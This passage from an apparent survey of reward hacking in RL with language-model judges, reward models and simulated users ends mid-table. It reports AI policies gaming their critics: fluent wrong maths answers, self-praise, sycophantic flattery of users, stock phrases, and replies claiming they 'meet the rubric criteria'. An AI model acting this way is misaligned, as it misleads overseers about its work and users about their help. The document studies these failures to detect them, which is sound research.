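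In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) used tasks closer to conversation. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to follow instructions or answer health questions, and a language model scored its replies. They gave this judge a known flaw by adding 0.5 to the score of any reply that contained a chosen feature, such as self-praise or a particular format. They measured quality by the score without the bonus.

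The policy exploited the flaw in six of eight experiments. The exceptions were a bonus for blessings in instruction following and one for a fixed format in health answers. The researchers suggest that the policy rarely produced these features on those tasks, which would mean low exposure. In the other six, exploitation began between steps 68 and 478. It tended to begin later when the feature was less common in good replies than in bad ones early in training. Exposure does not account for this link between the feature and reply quality. A feature that appears mostly in good replies also spreads because training rewards those replies for their quality.

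Training with a bonus for self-praise lowered the model's score on a benchmark of health questions from 42.8 to 36.1, whereas training without a bonus raised it to 47.4.

### Wrong answers that sound right

A policy can exploit a critic without a trick if the critic already accepts many of the policy's ordinary mistakes. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on school mathematics with GRPO, using eight judges in 12 policy–judge pairs. The judges saw the problem and the proposed solution but, like a critic reading a support conversation, not the correct answer. The reward was the judge's estimated probability that the policy's answer was right.

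The table shows seven of the pairs, followed by control runs that used the true answers as the reward. It compares the start of training with step 150, on 200 problems that the policies had not trained on.

| Source of reward | Policy size | Judge accepts | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.5 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
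| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.5 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 0.5 billion | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 1.5 billion | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 1.5 billion | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |
| True answers | 0.5 billion | not applicable | 33% → 32% |
| True answers | 1.5 billion | not applicable | 61% → 65% |

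Acceptance rose in all 11 pairs for which Wang recorded it. Accuracy, averaged over repeated runs, did not rise more than four percentage points above its starting value in any pair, and it collapsed with the weaker judges.

On a larger set of 500 problems, control runs that trained on true answers improved the 1.5-billion-parameter policy by 5.4 points, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 9.6. The method could therefore improve this policy, but the judges' rewards did not. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy gained only 2.2 points, too few to distinguish from no gain. Its failure to improve under a judge may be due more to the short training or the small model than to the judge, but these do not explain its steep falls under the weakest judges.

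Rough arithmetic explains why the judges differed so much. In the first steps with the 3-billion-parameter judge, about 24% of the small policy's training answers were right. At the threshold that Wang used to measure acceptance, this judge accepted 80% of right answers and 26.5% of wrong ones. Accepted right answers therefore made up $0.24 \times 0.80$, or 19%, of all answers, and accepted wrong ones made up $0.76 \times 0.265$, or 20%. With the OLMo-2 judge, accepted wrong answers outnumbered accepted right ones by nearly two to one. With the 7-billion-parameter judge and the larger policy, accepted right answers outnumbered accepted wrong ones by almost four to one. The exposed pattern here is a fluent wrong solution, which the policies produced constantly without any planting.

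The exploits therefore looked like ordinary mistakes. In one, the policy correctly calculated that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the answer. Of 220 wrong answers that a judge had accepted, 127 resulted from a faulty plan and 54 from an arithmetic slip. A search for strange symbols or suspiciously long replies would have missed almost all of them.

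Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found the same divergence in a model that judged its own answers. Zhou deliberately kept the accuracy of its answers low by having it respond without writing out its reasoning. Training raised the share of answers the model accepted from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, acceptance and accuracy did not diverge.

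Zhou also derives a limit on the overstatement. If a share $a$ of answers is right, and the judge wrongly accepts a share FPR of the wrong answers and wrongly rejects a share FNR of the right ones, then

$$\text{acceptance} - a = (1-a)\,\text{FPR} - a\,\text{FNR} \le 1-a.$$

A critic can overstate a policy's success rate by at most the share of its answers that are wrong. That limit is 10 percentage points for a policy that is right 90% of the time, and 70 points for a support system that helps 30 people in 100.

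### The judge's skill or its lead over the policy

Researchers disagree about what determines how fast and how far a policy exploits its critic's errors. It could be the critic's own skill or how much more skilled it is than the policy. If only the critic's own skill matters, a good critic stays useful as policies improve, but if its lead matters, developers have to improve the critic every time they improve the policy.

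Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that exploitation worsens when the judge is weaker than the policy. In their baseline experiment at Google DeepMind, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class solved difficult mathematics problems, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged the solutions. The policy's accuracy started slightly below the judge's, which was about 66%, and soon passed it. It peaked at about 73%, then fell while the policy's reward kept rising. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response length, exploitation began sooner. This result is consistent with exploitation depending on the judge's skill or on the gap between judge and policy, because the change lowered the judge's skill both in absolute terms and relative to the policy.

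To separate the two accounts, an experiment needs a skilled judge with a small lead and a less skilled judge with a large one. Wang planned two comparisons of this kind. The measure of a judge's skill is its AUC, the probability that it scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. Its lead is

$$\log\frac{\text{AUC}}{1-\text{AUC}} - \log\frac{\text{policy accuracy}}{1-\text{policy accuracy}}.$$

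By this measure, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge led the small policy by 2.40, while the more skilled 7-billion-parameter judge led the larger policy by only 1.49. Yet the judge with the larger lead was exploited sooner. The small policy had used up half of its judge's remaining room for error after about 26 steps, compared with 90 for the larger policy. By steps 101 to 150, the small policy had used up 82% of that room and the larger policy 41%. The second comparison showed a difference in the same direction.

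This is evidence against the lead being the only cause, but the 12 pairs together can't settle the question. The depth of exploitation correlated at −0.69 with the judge's skill and −0.30 with its lead, and only the first correlation is clearly different from zero. For the speed of exploitation, neither correlation is clearly different from zero. Wang could not show that skill predicts either outcome better than the lead does. With only two policies, the lead is always the judge's skill score minus one of two fixed numbers, so the two measures mostly rise and fall together. Testing more policies of different strengths would make the two easier to distinguish.

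The pairs also provide little evidence about judges weaker than their policies, the case that concerns Kenton and colleagues. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did. Its results showed no sign that the lead matters, but it came from a different model family, and the judge it was compared with already accepted nearly every wrong answer by the end of training.

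In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained creative-writing policies on a judge's choices between pairs of stories and measured quality with a separate 32-billion-parameter judge. For a 4-billion-parameter policy, larger judges generally gave better results, even when the judge was already larger than the policy, which supports the view that the judge's skill matters. But with a fixed judge that reasoned before answering, the largest policy's quality peaked at about step 130 and then declined, while smaller policies kept improving for much longer, as the lead account predicts. With a judge that answered immediately, larger policies reached higher quality without this early decline.

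The quality measure was itself a language model, trained on Reddit votes, and it may also have missed some flaws. One highly rated policy began 94% of its stories with the same line.

A judge's skill, as measured by accuracy or AUC, does not always predict how well it holds up during policy training. Wang found that judges with a higher AUC held up better, while Lyu and colleagues found a case in which the more accurate judge was exploited more often. Wang used general-purpose models without further training, and the policies fooled them with ordinary wrong solutions, the kind of error that an AUC computed on ordinary solutions measures. The judge exploited in the other study had been specially trained, and its weakness was with answers that such a test does not cover. Raychev and colleagues saved a judge at several points in its own training and found that a version with 79.2% accuracy produced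 a better policy than a later one with 82.3%.

### Scores that help first and mislead later

The classic account of reward exploitation describes a score that is useful at first. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a large reward model stand in for people. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then optimized policies against the smaller models. As a policy moved away from its starting point, the large model's score first rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. For reinforcement learning, the large model's score followed

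$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}},$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the divergence from the starting policy. The coefficient $\alpha$ describes how quickly quality improves at first, and $\beta$ how strongly exploitation eats into the gain.

Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $\log d^* = \alpha/\beta - 1$, where the score is $\beta d^*$. The score returns to its starting value at $\log d = \alpha/\beta$, which is $e \approx 2.7$ times the distance to the peak, or about 7.4 times the divergence, whatever the two coefficients are. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, for example, the score peaks at a divergence of 7.4 and is back to its starting value at about 55.

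Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so policies could improve for longer before the decline. Policy size mattered surprisingly little. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence and ended with similar gaps between the two scores. This is evidence against the lead account, but it comes from only two sizes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula also fits methods that train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model.

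More preference data raises the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and $K$ the divergence that the developer allows. By this rule, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 increases the achievable gain by only about 12%. The rule does not apply directly to a prompted critic, which has no such training set of its own.

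Kenton and colleagues' baseline rose and then fell, as Gao and colleagues described. Most of the pairs in Wang's study did not follow this pattern, because acceptance rose without any detectable gain in accuracy. Whether training helps at first probably depends on how rewards are initially split between good and bad replies. If most rewards go to good replies, the policy improves until good replies become harder to find than flattering bad ones. There may be no initial improvement if bad replies already receive as many rewards as good ones.

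When quality rises and then falls during training, a developer can preserve the gain by stopping at the peak, but finding the peak requires gold labels. A KL penalty may do no more than early stopping, since Gao and colleagues found that the two had similar effects on quality. When the critic's errors lower quality from the first step, no stopping point is better than the start, and the developer needs a different critic or a better starting policy.

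### What carries over to conversation

No one has repeated these experiments with a dialogue policy, so any conclusions about conversation are inferences. The studies that measured exposure and compared policy–judge pairs used policies of at most 1.5 billion parameters, trained briefly on mathematics without a KL penalty. Larger policies may find patterns that no researcher has listed.

Exposure should matter in dialogue training too, because its effect follows from how policy-gradient training works. In the running example, the support system uses an overrated closing line in 1% of conversations, and the critic always accepts it. With 256 conversations per step, the system would receive up to about 2.6 undeserved rewards per step, or fewer if some of those conversations deserved a reward anyway. That is around the level at which patterns began to spread rapidly in the mathematics runs. This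 level depends on the learning rate, the group size and the length of training, so it can't serve as a safety limit for other systems.

A moderate KL penalty would not necessarily stop the line from spreading. If the line goes from appearing in 1% of conversations to appearing in all of them, the divergence is at least $\log 100 \approx 4.6$. With $\beta = 0.04$, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, the penalty subtracts about 0.18 from the basic objective, while the critic's acceptance rate rises by about 0.7, from 0.3 to 1. The penalty would have to be about four times as large to cancel that gain.

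Hard cases may be as dangerous in conversation as in mathematics. Some people's problems can't be solved in eight turns, and the critic will rarely reward honest support for them. Under GRPO, conversations with the people the system is least able to help would then do the most to train it to mislead the critic. PPDPP does not compare conversations within groups, so it would not have this particular problem.

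The policy's range of actions should matter most. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) used a traffic simulation where a program controlled the acceleration of some cars. They varied the program's range of actions by rounding its choices to coarser or finer steps. With finer control, the program earned about the same flawed reward but did worse on the true objective. This fits the idea that a policy with more precise actions has more ways to exploit an error, though controlling traffic is very different from conversation.

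A policy that writes its own replies could use a line the critic overrates in every reply. A planner that only chooses among eight strategies, leaving a separate, unchanging model to write the replies, can only favour the strategies that make such a line more likely. Suppose the model uses the line in 1% of its replies overall but in 5% when the planner tells it to reflect the person's feelings. By always choosing that strategy, the planner could raise the chance that the line appears at least once in an eight-turn conversation from about 8% to at most about 34%.

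A critic can still overrate a strategy itself, and training a planner would find that error quickly. If the planner starts by choosing evenly among eight strategies, it uses each in about 12% of turns, so none is too rare for training to discover. A critic that overrates concrete suggestions would soon produce a planner that gives advice before the problem is clear, much as He and colleagues observed with LDPP. A policy that writes its own replies can learn the same habit and also find the wording that makes the critic rate the advice as most helpful.

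## What exploited critics have produced in conversational systems

Exploits are harder to identify in conversation than in mathematics, where a wrong answer stays wrong however many judges accept it. Most conversational exploits are things that people also say, and they become faults only when a system says them constantly. Since 2025, several research groups and OpenAI have described such cases in detail. In all of them, the policy writes its own replies, and the rewards come from prompted judges, trained reward models, user ratings and, in one case, a source that OpenAI has not described. None of the rewards comes from a critic that, like PPDPP's, decides whether a whole conversation has succeeded. The cases therefore show which habits a flawed reward can reinforce, but they are weaker evidence of how often PPDPP's kind of critic fails.

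### Guessing what a person would say next

Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write the next line of an everyday conversation between two people. Such a model could play the user when developers train a dialogue policy. For each conversation, the model wrote 16 candidate lines without seeing the line a person had actually written. The judge, a copy of the same model without this training, compared each candidate with the person's line. It awarded up to one point for having the same meaning and up to one for containing all the same information. The researchers used GRPO to train the model to raise the total.

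One version of the policy reasoned in writing before it answered, and another answered directly. The judge's scores rose throughout training for both. Gandhi and colleagues also measured the average log-probability that the model gave to the real lines, where closer to zero is better, and ran a blind comparison in which two people chose between the model's line and the real one. Neither measure was part of the reward.

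| Training | Judge's reward (maximum 2) | Log-probability of real lines | Win rate against real lines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | not reported | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge's reward, direct answer | about 1.4 | −4.4 | no wins |
| Judge's reward, with reasoning | about 1.8 | −10.2 | no wins |
| Imitation of real lines | not applicable | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Log-probability of real lines, with reasoning | not applicable | −1.24 | 49.75% |

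The fall in log-probability would prove little by itself, because a model can give the exact human wording a low probability and still write good lines. The human comparison is stronger evidence, since the model's line won more than a third of the time before training and never won in 100 conversations after training against the judge.

The trained policies wrote long monologues, repeatedly reaffirmed what the other person had said and asked needless questions. They also copied recent lines word for word and sometimes put several alternative replies in brackets. The completeness score probably explains much of this. Suppose the real line could contain any one of four pieces of information, all equally likely. A natural reply that includes one of them is complete a quarter of the time, while a reply that includes all four is always complete. The longer reply therefore scores higher on average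 unless the judge deducts enough for the extra material.

Gandhi and colleagues had checked their judging criteria before training. On 50 lines that people had rated, the scores of Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, correlated above 0.5 with the human ratings for both meaning and completeness. The small judge's scores correlated above 0.5 with Claude's. A correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation, which leaves plenty of room for error. They had also considered scoring style and the speaker's intention, but dropped both because even Claude agreed poorly with people on them. The reward therefore did not directly check style, where the replies went most visibly wrong.

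Filters stopped some of the simpler exploits, and a reward based on length led to new ones. The policy had learned these exploits against the small judge, and all of them worked less well on Claude, which was too expensive to use in training. A policy trained against Claude might have found different exploits.

The solution that worked was to drop the judge and train directly on the probability of the real lines. This is possible when the aim is to imitate people, but a developer who wants a support system to do better than its transcripts can't rely on it.

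### Counselling replies that please a reward model

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 35-billion-parameter model to write a counsellor's next reply, starting from 10,000 excerpts of real, anonymised conversations. The reward was based on clinical psychologists' preferences, and the critic was a reward model that outputs a number. The critic was trained on about 30,000 samples and picked the preferred reply in 78.5% of test pairs.

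Baldo and colleagues used MindEval as an independent measure. In this benchmark, one language model plays a patient for ten turns and another grades the counselling from 1 to 6. The policy's MindEval score rose to 3.69, then fell to 3.37 by the end of training at step 200, while the reward model's score kept rising. Two other language models graded the same conversations, and their scores fell similarly, from 3.85 to 3.54 and from 3.90 to 3.36. No people graded the conversations, so all the graders could share a bias, but it would have to be in the opposite direction from the reward model's.

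The decline was uneven across MindEval's five criteria:

| Criterion | At the peak | Average for steps 150–200 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural, unformulaic communication | 3.29 | 2.52 |
| Relationship with the patient | 3.76 | 3.51 |
| Assessment and response | 3.60 | 3.37 |
| Ethical and professional conduct | 4.13 | 3.98 |
| Clinical accuracy and competence | 3.66 | 3.54 |

Communication accounts for about half of the total loss. The share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. By the end of training, more than 90% of replies showed at least one of 20 bad habits that another language model had identified. The average reply showed more than four, almost three times as many as at the start. The habits included asking several questions at once, offering a menu of options, repeating the patient's words at length and explaining the science behind a simple exercise.

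These habits can keep a model from following what a patient says. In one example, a patient mentioned meeting their wife after her dentist's appointment and having ice cream together. The trained model misread this clear story as an account of a first date. It called the story a lovely image, asked what she had been like "on that first date", and then asked whether the patient would rather discuss family or something else.

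Baldo and colleagues then tested whether training on longer conversations would prevent the problem. In the first experiment, the policy wrote only one reply to an existing conversation, so the reward model never received a conversation in which the policy began five replies in a row with "Okay". In the new experiment, the policy wrote up to four replies in a conversation with a simulated patient. The reward model scored each reply in the context of the conversation so far, and the average score was the reward.

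The MindEval score again rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. The monitoring model again identified habits of asking several questions at once and asking either/or questions. It also found inflated praise for ordinary remarks and stock closing questions. Access to the earlier replies allowed the reward model to penalize repetition but did not ensure that it would.

Retraining the reward model didn't solve the problem either. The researchers added about 15,000 pairs in which the preferred reply had none of the known habits and the rejected one had at least one. The new reward model was no more accurate on the test set (78.6%), and the policy exploited it too, mostly through different habits. Penalties that a language model wrote and updated during training helped, keeping the final MindEval score at 3.80.

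In the same study, a policy trained against a reward model for short stories became even more repetitive. It used the word "galactic" in almost every story, whatever the prompt.

### A chatbot that liked goblins

A similar verbal habit reached the public in ChatGPT, which began using metaphors about goblins and other creatures. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to training for a user-selectable "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions asked for a playful, enthusiastic mentor. During reinforcement learning, a reward signal that encouraged replies in this style turned out to favour the creature metaphors. OpenAI doesn't say whether a prompted language model, a trained reward model or something else produced the score, so the case is evidence about flawed rewards in general and only possibly about language-model critics.

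The first clear signs came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users' complaints that the model was overfamiliar led to a check, and a safety researcher who had noticed the model mentioning goblins and gremlins asked for both words to be included. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

Goblin mentions rose further with GPT-5.4. A second investigation found that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

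OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined. The preference was therefore widespread, but this figure doesn't measure how much mentioning a creature raised the score.

Only replies written under the Nerdy instructions earned the reward, but the habit also appeared without them. As training went on, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. The absolute increases could still have been very different, but the training had clearly changed the model's general habits. Some of its outputs then became training examples for later models, which gave the habit a second way to spread. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for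 GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words from training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and its use of "goblin" rose again even though it never had a Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction for Codex to suppress mentions of the creatures.

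A goblin metaphor is a reasonable response to a request for playful language, and any single one might deserve its high score. The problem was how often the metaphors appeared, which a reward for individual replies can't measure. The same is true of "Okay" in the counselling study.

### When users supply the reward

Human feedback can also produce exploits. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

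The GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable replies, so they probably made the sycophancy worse. OpenAI does not report an experiment that removed the ratings and kept the other changes, so the ratings' exact contribution is unknown. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days before that assessment, also attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

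OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. The standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. It completed the release on Friday, April 25, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and began to restore the previous version on Monday.

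The user trial was partly circular because OpenAI normally judges such trials by measures that include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to the reward. Replacing a language-model critic with people therefore doesn't remove the problem if they rate how a reply feels when the developer wants to know whether it helped.

### Replies that grade themselves

Some developers try to make a critic harder to please by giving it a rubric, a list of criteria written for each question. The judge decides separately whether a reply meets each criterion. With $g_j = 1$ for a criterion it judges present and $0$ otherwise, a common form of the reward is

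$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j g_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j},$$

where $w_j$ is the criterion's weight, which is negative for faults. A policy can raise this score by giving a better answer or by persuading the judge that the answer already meets the criteria.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, describe a policy that learned to persuade the judge scoring it. They first trained a model to imitate a larger model's answers to science questions, which the larger model wrote with access to the rubrics. They then trained the imitating model using rubric scores from a 32-billion-parameter judge as the reward. Asked to derive a formula in statistical physics, the trained model described a derivation without providing it. Its answer stated that it was at least 7,000 words long, that each section was clearly labelled and that "the response meets the rubric criteria". The judge gave it full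 marks. A policy prepared differently wrote out equations for the same question and scored 0.648.

After 600 steps, a search for such phrases flagged 75.2% of the policy's replies. When the researchers told the same judge to give no credit for mere claims and had it regrade the flagged replies, the policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, a drop of about 0.57 per flagged reply. In the policy that had been prepared differently, the search flagged 1.7% of replies, and the average fell only from 0.894 to 0.889.

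The exploit may have come from the imitation stage. The larger model was given a rubric and wrote its answers to satisfy it. The policy was never given the rubrics, but it could have picked up some of the larger model's language about meeting requirements by imitating those answers. Imitation would have made this language common enough in the policy's outputs for reinforcement learning to find.

*OPD Before RL* tests the trick on science questions, but a support system could easily do the equivalent by telling the patient that they have now worked through the problem together. A critic that does not check the claim could accept it as evidence that they had. *AdvancedIF* (2025), which trains models to follow instructions, reports similar claims, such as "all instructions are followed". It added two criteria: whether the reply was free of artefacts such as long self-evaluations, and whether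 it was complete. It reports that this fully solved the problem in its experiments.

Other ways of pleasing a rubric judge leave no such obvious phrases. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions without planting any flaw in the judge. They compared a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models from different companies then checked the judge's decisions. At each checkpoint, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated the weighted share that all three checkers rejected:

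$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of new credits that all three reject}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}.$$

With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. In the medical runs with the weak judge, policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters all started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. This is some evidence that the judge's own skill matters more than its skill relative to the policy's, although the comparison used only one judge.

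Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of error. In 36% of cases, the reply met only part of a criterion with several parts. For example, a criterion might require the reply to recommend seeing a doctor and say how soon, and the judge might give credit for the recommendation alone. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the reply hadn't stated, and in 29% it accepted a related point instead of the one required. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

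Even a judge that applies the rubric correctly can reward worse answers. When the three checkers used the rubric, they preferred the answer from the model given medical training with the strong judge on 85.8% of questions. When they judged overall quality without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness.

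The rubrics probably explain this. About 90% of their weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% went to checking correctness or penalising unwanted content. A policy could therefore earn more by adding material than by removing errors. The evidence is correlational, because Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a policy on rebalanced rubrics.

### What a reader of transcripts would notice

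The exploits divide into habits of style, agreement with the user and tricks aimed at the scoring format. A person who reads transcripts would catch some of them at once and could easily miss others. The table gives a rough judgement for each:

| Exploit | Kind | Noticeable in one transcript? | Noticeable across many? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Several replies in brackets | Scoring format | Yes | Yes |
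| Claims to meet the rubric | Scoring format | Yes | Yes |
| Half-met criteria | Scoring format | Only by checking against the rubric | Only by checking against the rubric |
| Long monologues | Style | Usually | Yes |
| "Okay" or a goblin | Style | No | Yes |
| Several questions at once | Style | Perhaps, to a clinician | Yes |
| Flattery and validation | Agreement | Sometimes | If the reader looks for them |

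Wang, Hao and colleagues' experiments with planted judge biases support the view that exploitation is easier to detect across many transcripts than in one. Two language-model monitors that checked training outputs one checkpoint at a time flagged nothing in three of the six runs with exploitation. All three involved health answers, where the policy had learned to add stock closing phrases, reassuring endings or praise of its own answer. Showing a monitor the reward scores didn't help. Agents that could compare early and late outputs detected exploitation in all six runs, although their estimates of when it began were sometimes far off.

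People can recognise such habits reliably once they know what to look for. Five of the study's authors rated how prominent the planted habit was in 120 replies, without knowing when in training each reply came from, and pairs of raters agreed 85% of the time on average. But they had a definition and examples of the habit, which someone reading transcripts of a new system would not have.

General quality scores can miss these habits too. After one model was trained with a bonus for self-praise, its score on a strict instruction-following test fell from 31.7 to 23.7. Its score on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers, barely changed, from 10.3 to 10.5. The researchers suspect that the Arena-Hard evaluator shared some of the preferences the trained model had learned to satisfy.

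Length is the easiest style exploit to monitor because a program can count words. This exploit appeared in both the simulated dialogue study and the counselling study. A program can track a repeated opening or an unusual word just as easily, but only once someone suspects it.

Agreement with the user is the hardest to judge from a transcript because the user's reaction makes it look successful. Someone who hears that their anger is justified may thank the system and feel better, and a critic prompted to judge whether the patient feels better could correctly answer yes. To spot the fault, a reader needs to know what the user left out or what happened after they acted on the advice. A developer can test for it by describing the same quarrel to the system twice, once from each person's side, and checking whether it tells both that they are right.

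## When the simulated user is what gets exploited

A critic can label every transcript correctly and still reward a useless policy if the simulated user behaves in ways no real person would. Suppose a simulated patient writes that she lost a promotion to a colleague and hasn't slept properly for a week. The support system replies, "That sounds really hard, and I'm here for you." The patient answers that she feels so much better now. The critic labels the transcript "feels better", which correctly describes what the patient wrote.

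PPDPP's step penalty also gives this quick success a higher reward than the same verdict reached after three turns of finding out what happened. Training therefore favours the stock sentence, even though a real patient might thank the system for its kindness and still be unable to sleep that night.

Comparing the critic with human readers doesn't reveal this fault, because the readers would also conclude that the patient feels better. Let $C$ be the success rate that the critic reports with simulated users, $H$ the rate that human readers give the same transcripts, and $R$ the rate with real users. Then

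$$C - R = (C - H) + (H - R).$$

The first difference is the critic's error and the second is the simulated user's. If the three rates are 92%, 90% and 30%, the critic accounts for 2 points of the overstatement and the simulated user for 60.

### RLVER and the simulated user's mood

In *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), the simulated user both plays a person and keeps a numerical score of that person's mood, which becomes the reward. DeepSeek-V3 simulates the users, and the policy is a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that writes its own replies.

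Each simulated user has a personality, a detailed background story and a hidden wish that it must not reveal. After every reply from the policy, DeepSeek-V3 works through a fixed list of questions. It considers what the reply was meant to convey, whether it suits the hidden wish, what the character is thinking and how the character feels about the reply. It then gives a change of between −10 and +10, which updates the mood score $e_t$ on a scale from 0 to 100. A second prompt produces the character's next message in a tone that fits the new score. The conversation ends when the score reaches the top or bottom of the scale or the turns run out, and the reward is

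$$r = \frac{e_T}{100},$$

where $e_T$ is the final score.

Wang, Ma and colleagues call this reward "verifiable", meaning that the score follows from written reasoning steps that a person can inspect. In mathematics, the word usually means that a program can compare an answer with the correct one. Here, nothing outside the model confirms that a person in that situation would feel better. The hidden wishes also affect what earns a reward, and in 66 of the 500 training scenarios the user wants to hear that they are not at fault, whether or not that is true.

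The evidence that the score measures empathy comes from SAGE, the evaluation framework that supplied the simulated users. Wang, Ma and colleagues cite SAGE's strong correlations between the score and both ratings of empathy in single replies and the Barrett–Lennard Relationship Inventory, an established psychological questionnaire. These correlations were measured before the training, so, like an agreement check on a critic, they don't show whether the score still tracks empathy once a policy has been trained to raise it. Wang, Ma and colleagues report no test of the trained policy with real people.

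With the training user, the policy's average score rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 82.4. The share of conversations that reached the top of the scale rose from 2% to 42%. Wang, Ma and colleagues also built a more demanding user, which reveals less and responds well only to replies that address its hidden wish. The table shows average scores for policies trained with PPO, a policy-gradient method that uses a value network. Some of these policies wrote out their reasoning before each reply.

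| Policy | Tested with default user | Tested with demanding user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 13.3 | not reported |
| Trained with default user, reasoning | 79.2 | 59.6 |
| Trained with default user, no reasoning | 61.7 | 47.7 |
| Trained with demanding user, reasoning | 66.4 | 44.7 |
| Trained with demanding user, no reasoning | 19.8 | 25.9 |

The default user has a weakness much like the patient's in the invented example. According to Wang, Ma and colleagues, it may respond well to general encouragement that doesn't help it reach its goal. They also observed that policies trained without reasoning tended to settle on safe, generic replies such as "You're not alone". One of these policies still scored 61.7, more than four times the untrained model's score.

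A stricter simulated user did not fix the problem. Policies trained with the stricter user did worse even when tested with that user, probably because a weak starting policy got too little positive feedback to learn from.

Wang, Ma and colleagues argue that the policy learned real empathy, since its scores did not rise merely because its replies got longer, but length is only one possible exploit. They also found that praise and deep empathy became more frequent and more effective, but they measured effectiveness by the change in the simulated user's mood. A simulated user too easily pleased by praise would produce the same result.

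### A customer with predictable habits

*LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy to handle customer-service requests by talking to a simulated customer and changing records in a database. A program, rather than a critic, computes the reward by comparing the database with the correct final version. The policy can still exploit the simulated customer, for instance by learning phrasings that draw extra hints out of the model playing the customer.

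The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model twice, with DeepSeek-V3.2 simulating the customer. They set the customer's temperature to 0.1 in one run, so its answers hardly varied, and to 1.0 in the other. They then tested both policies on τ²-Bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, with two different models as the customer.

| Customer's temperature in training | Training reward | Test with DeepSeek-V3.2 | Test with GPT-4.1 |
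| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | Higher, and rose faster | Stayed high | Retail score peaked around steps 600–700, then fell sharply |
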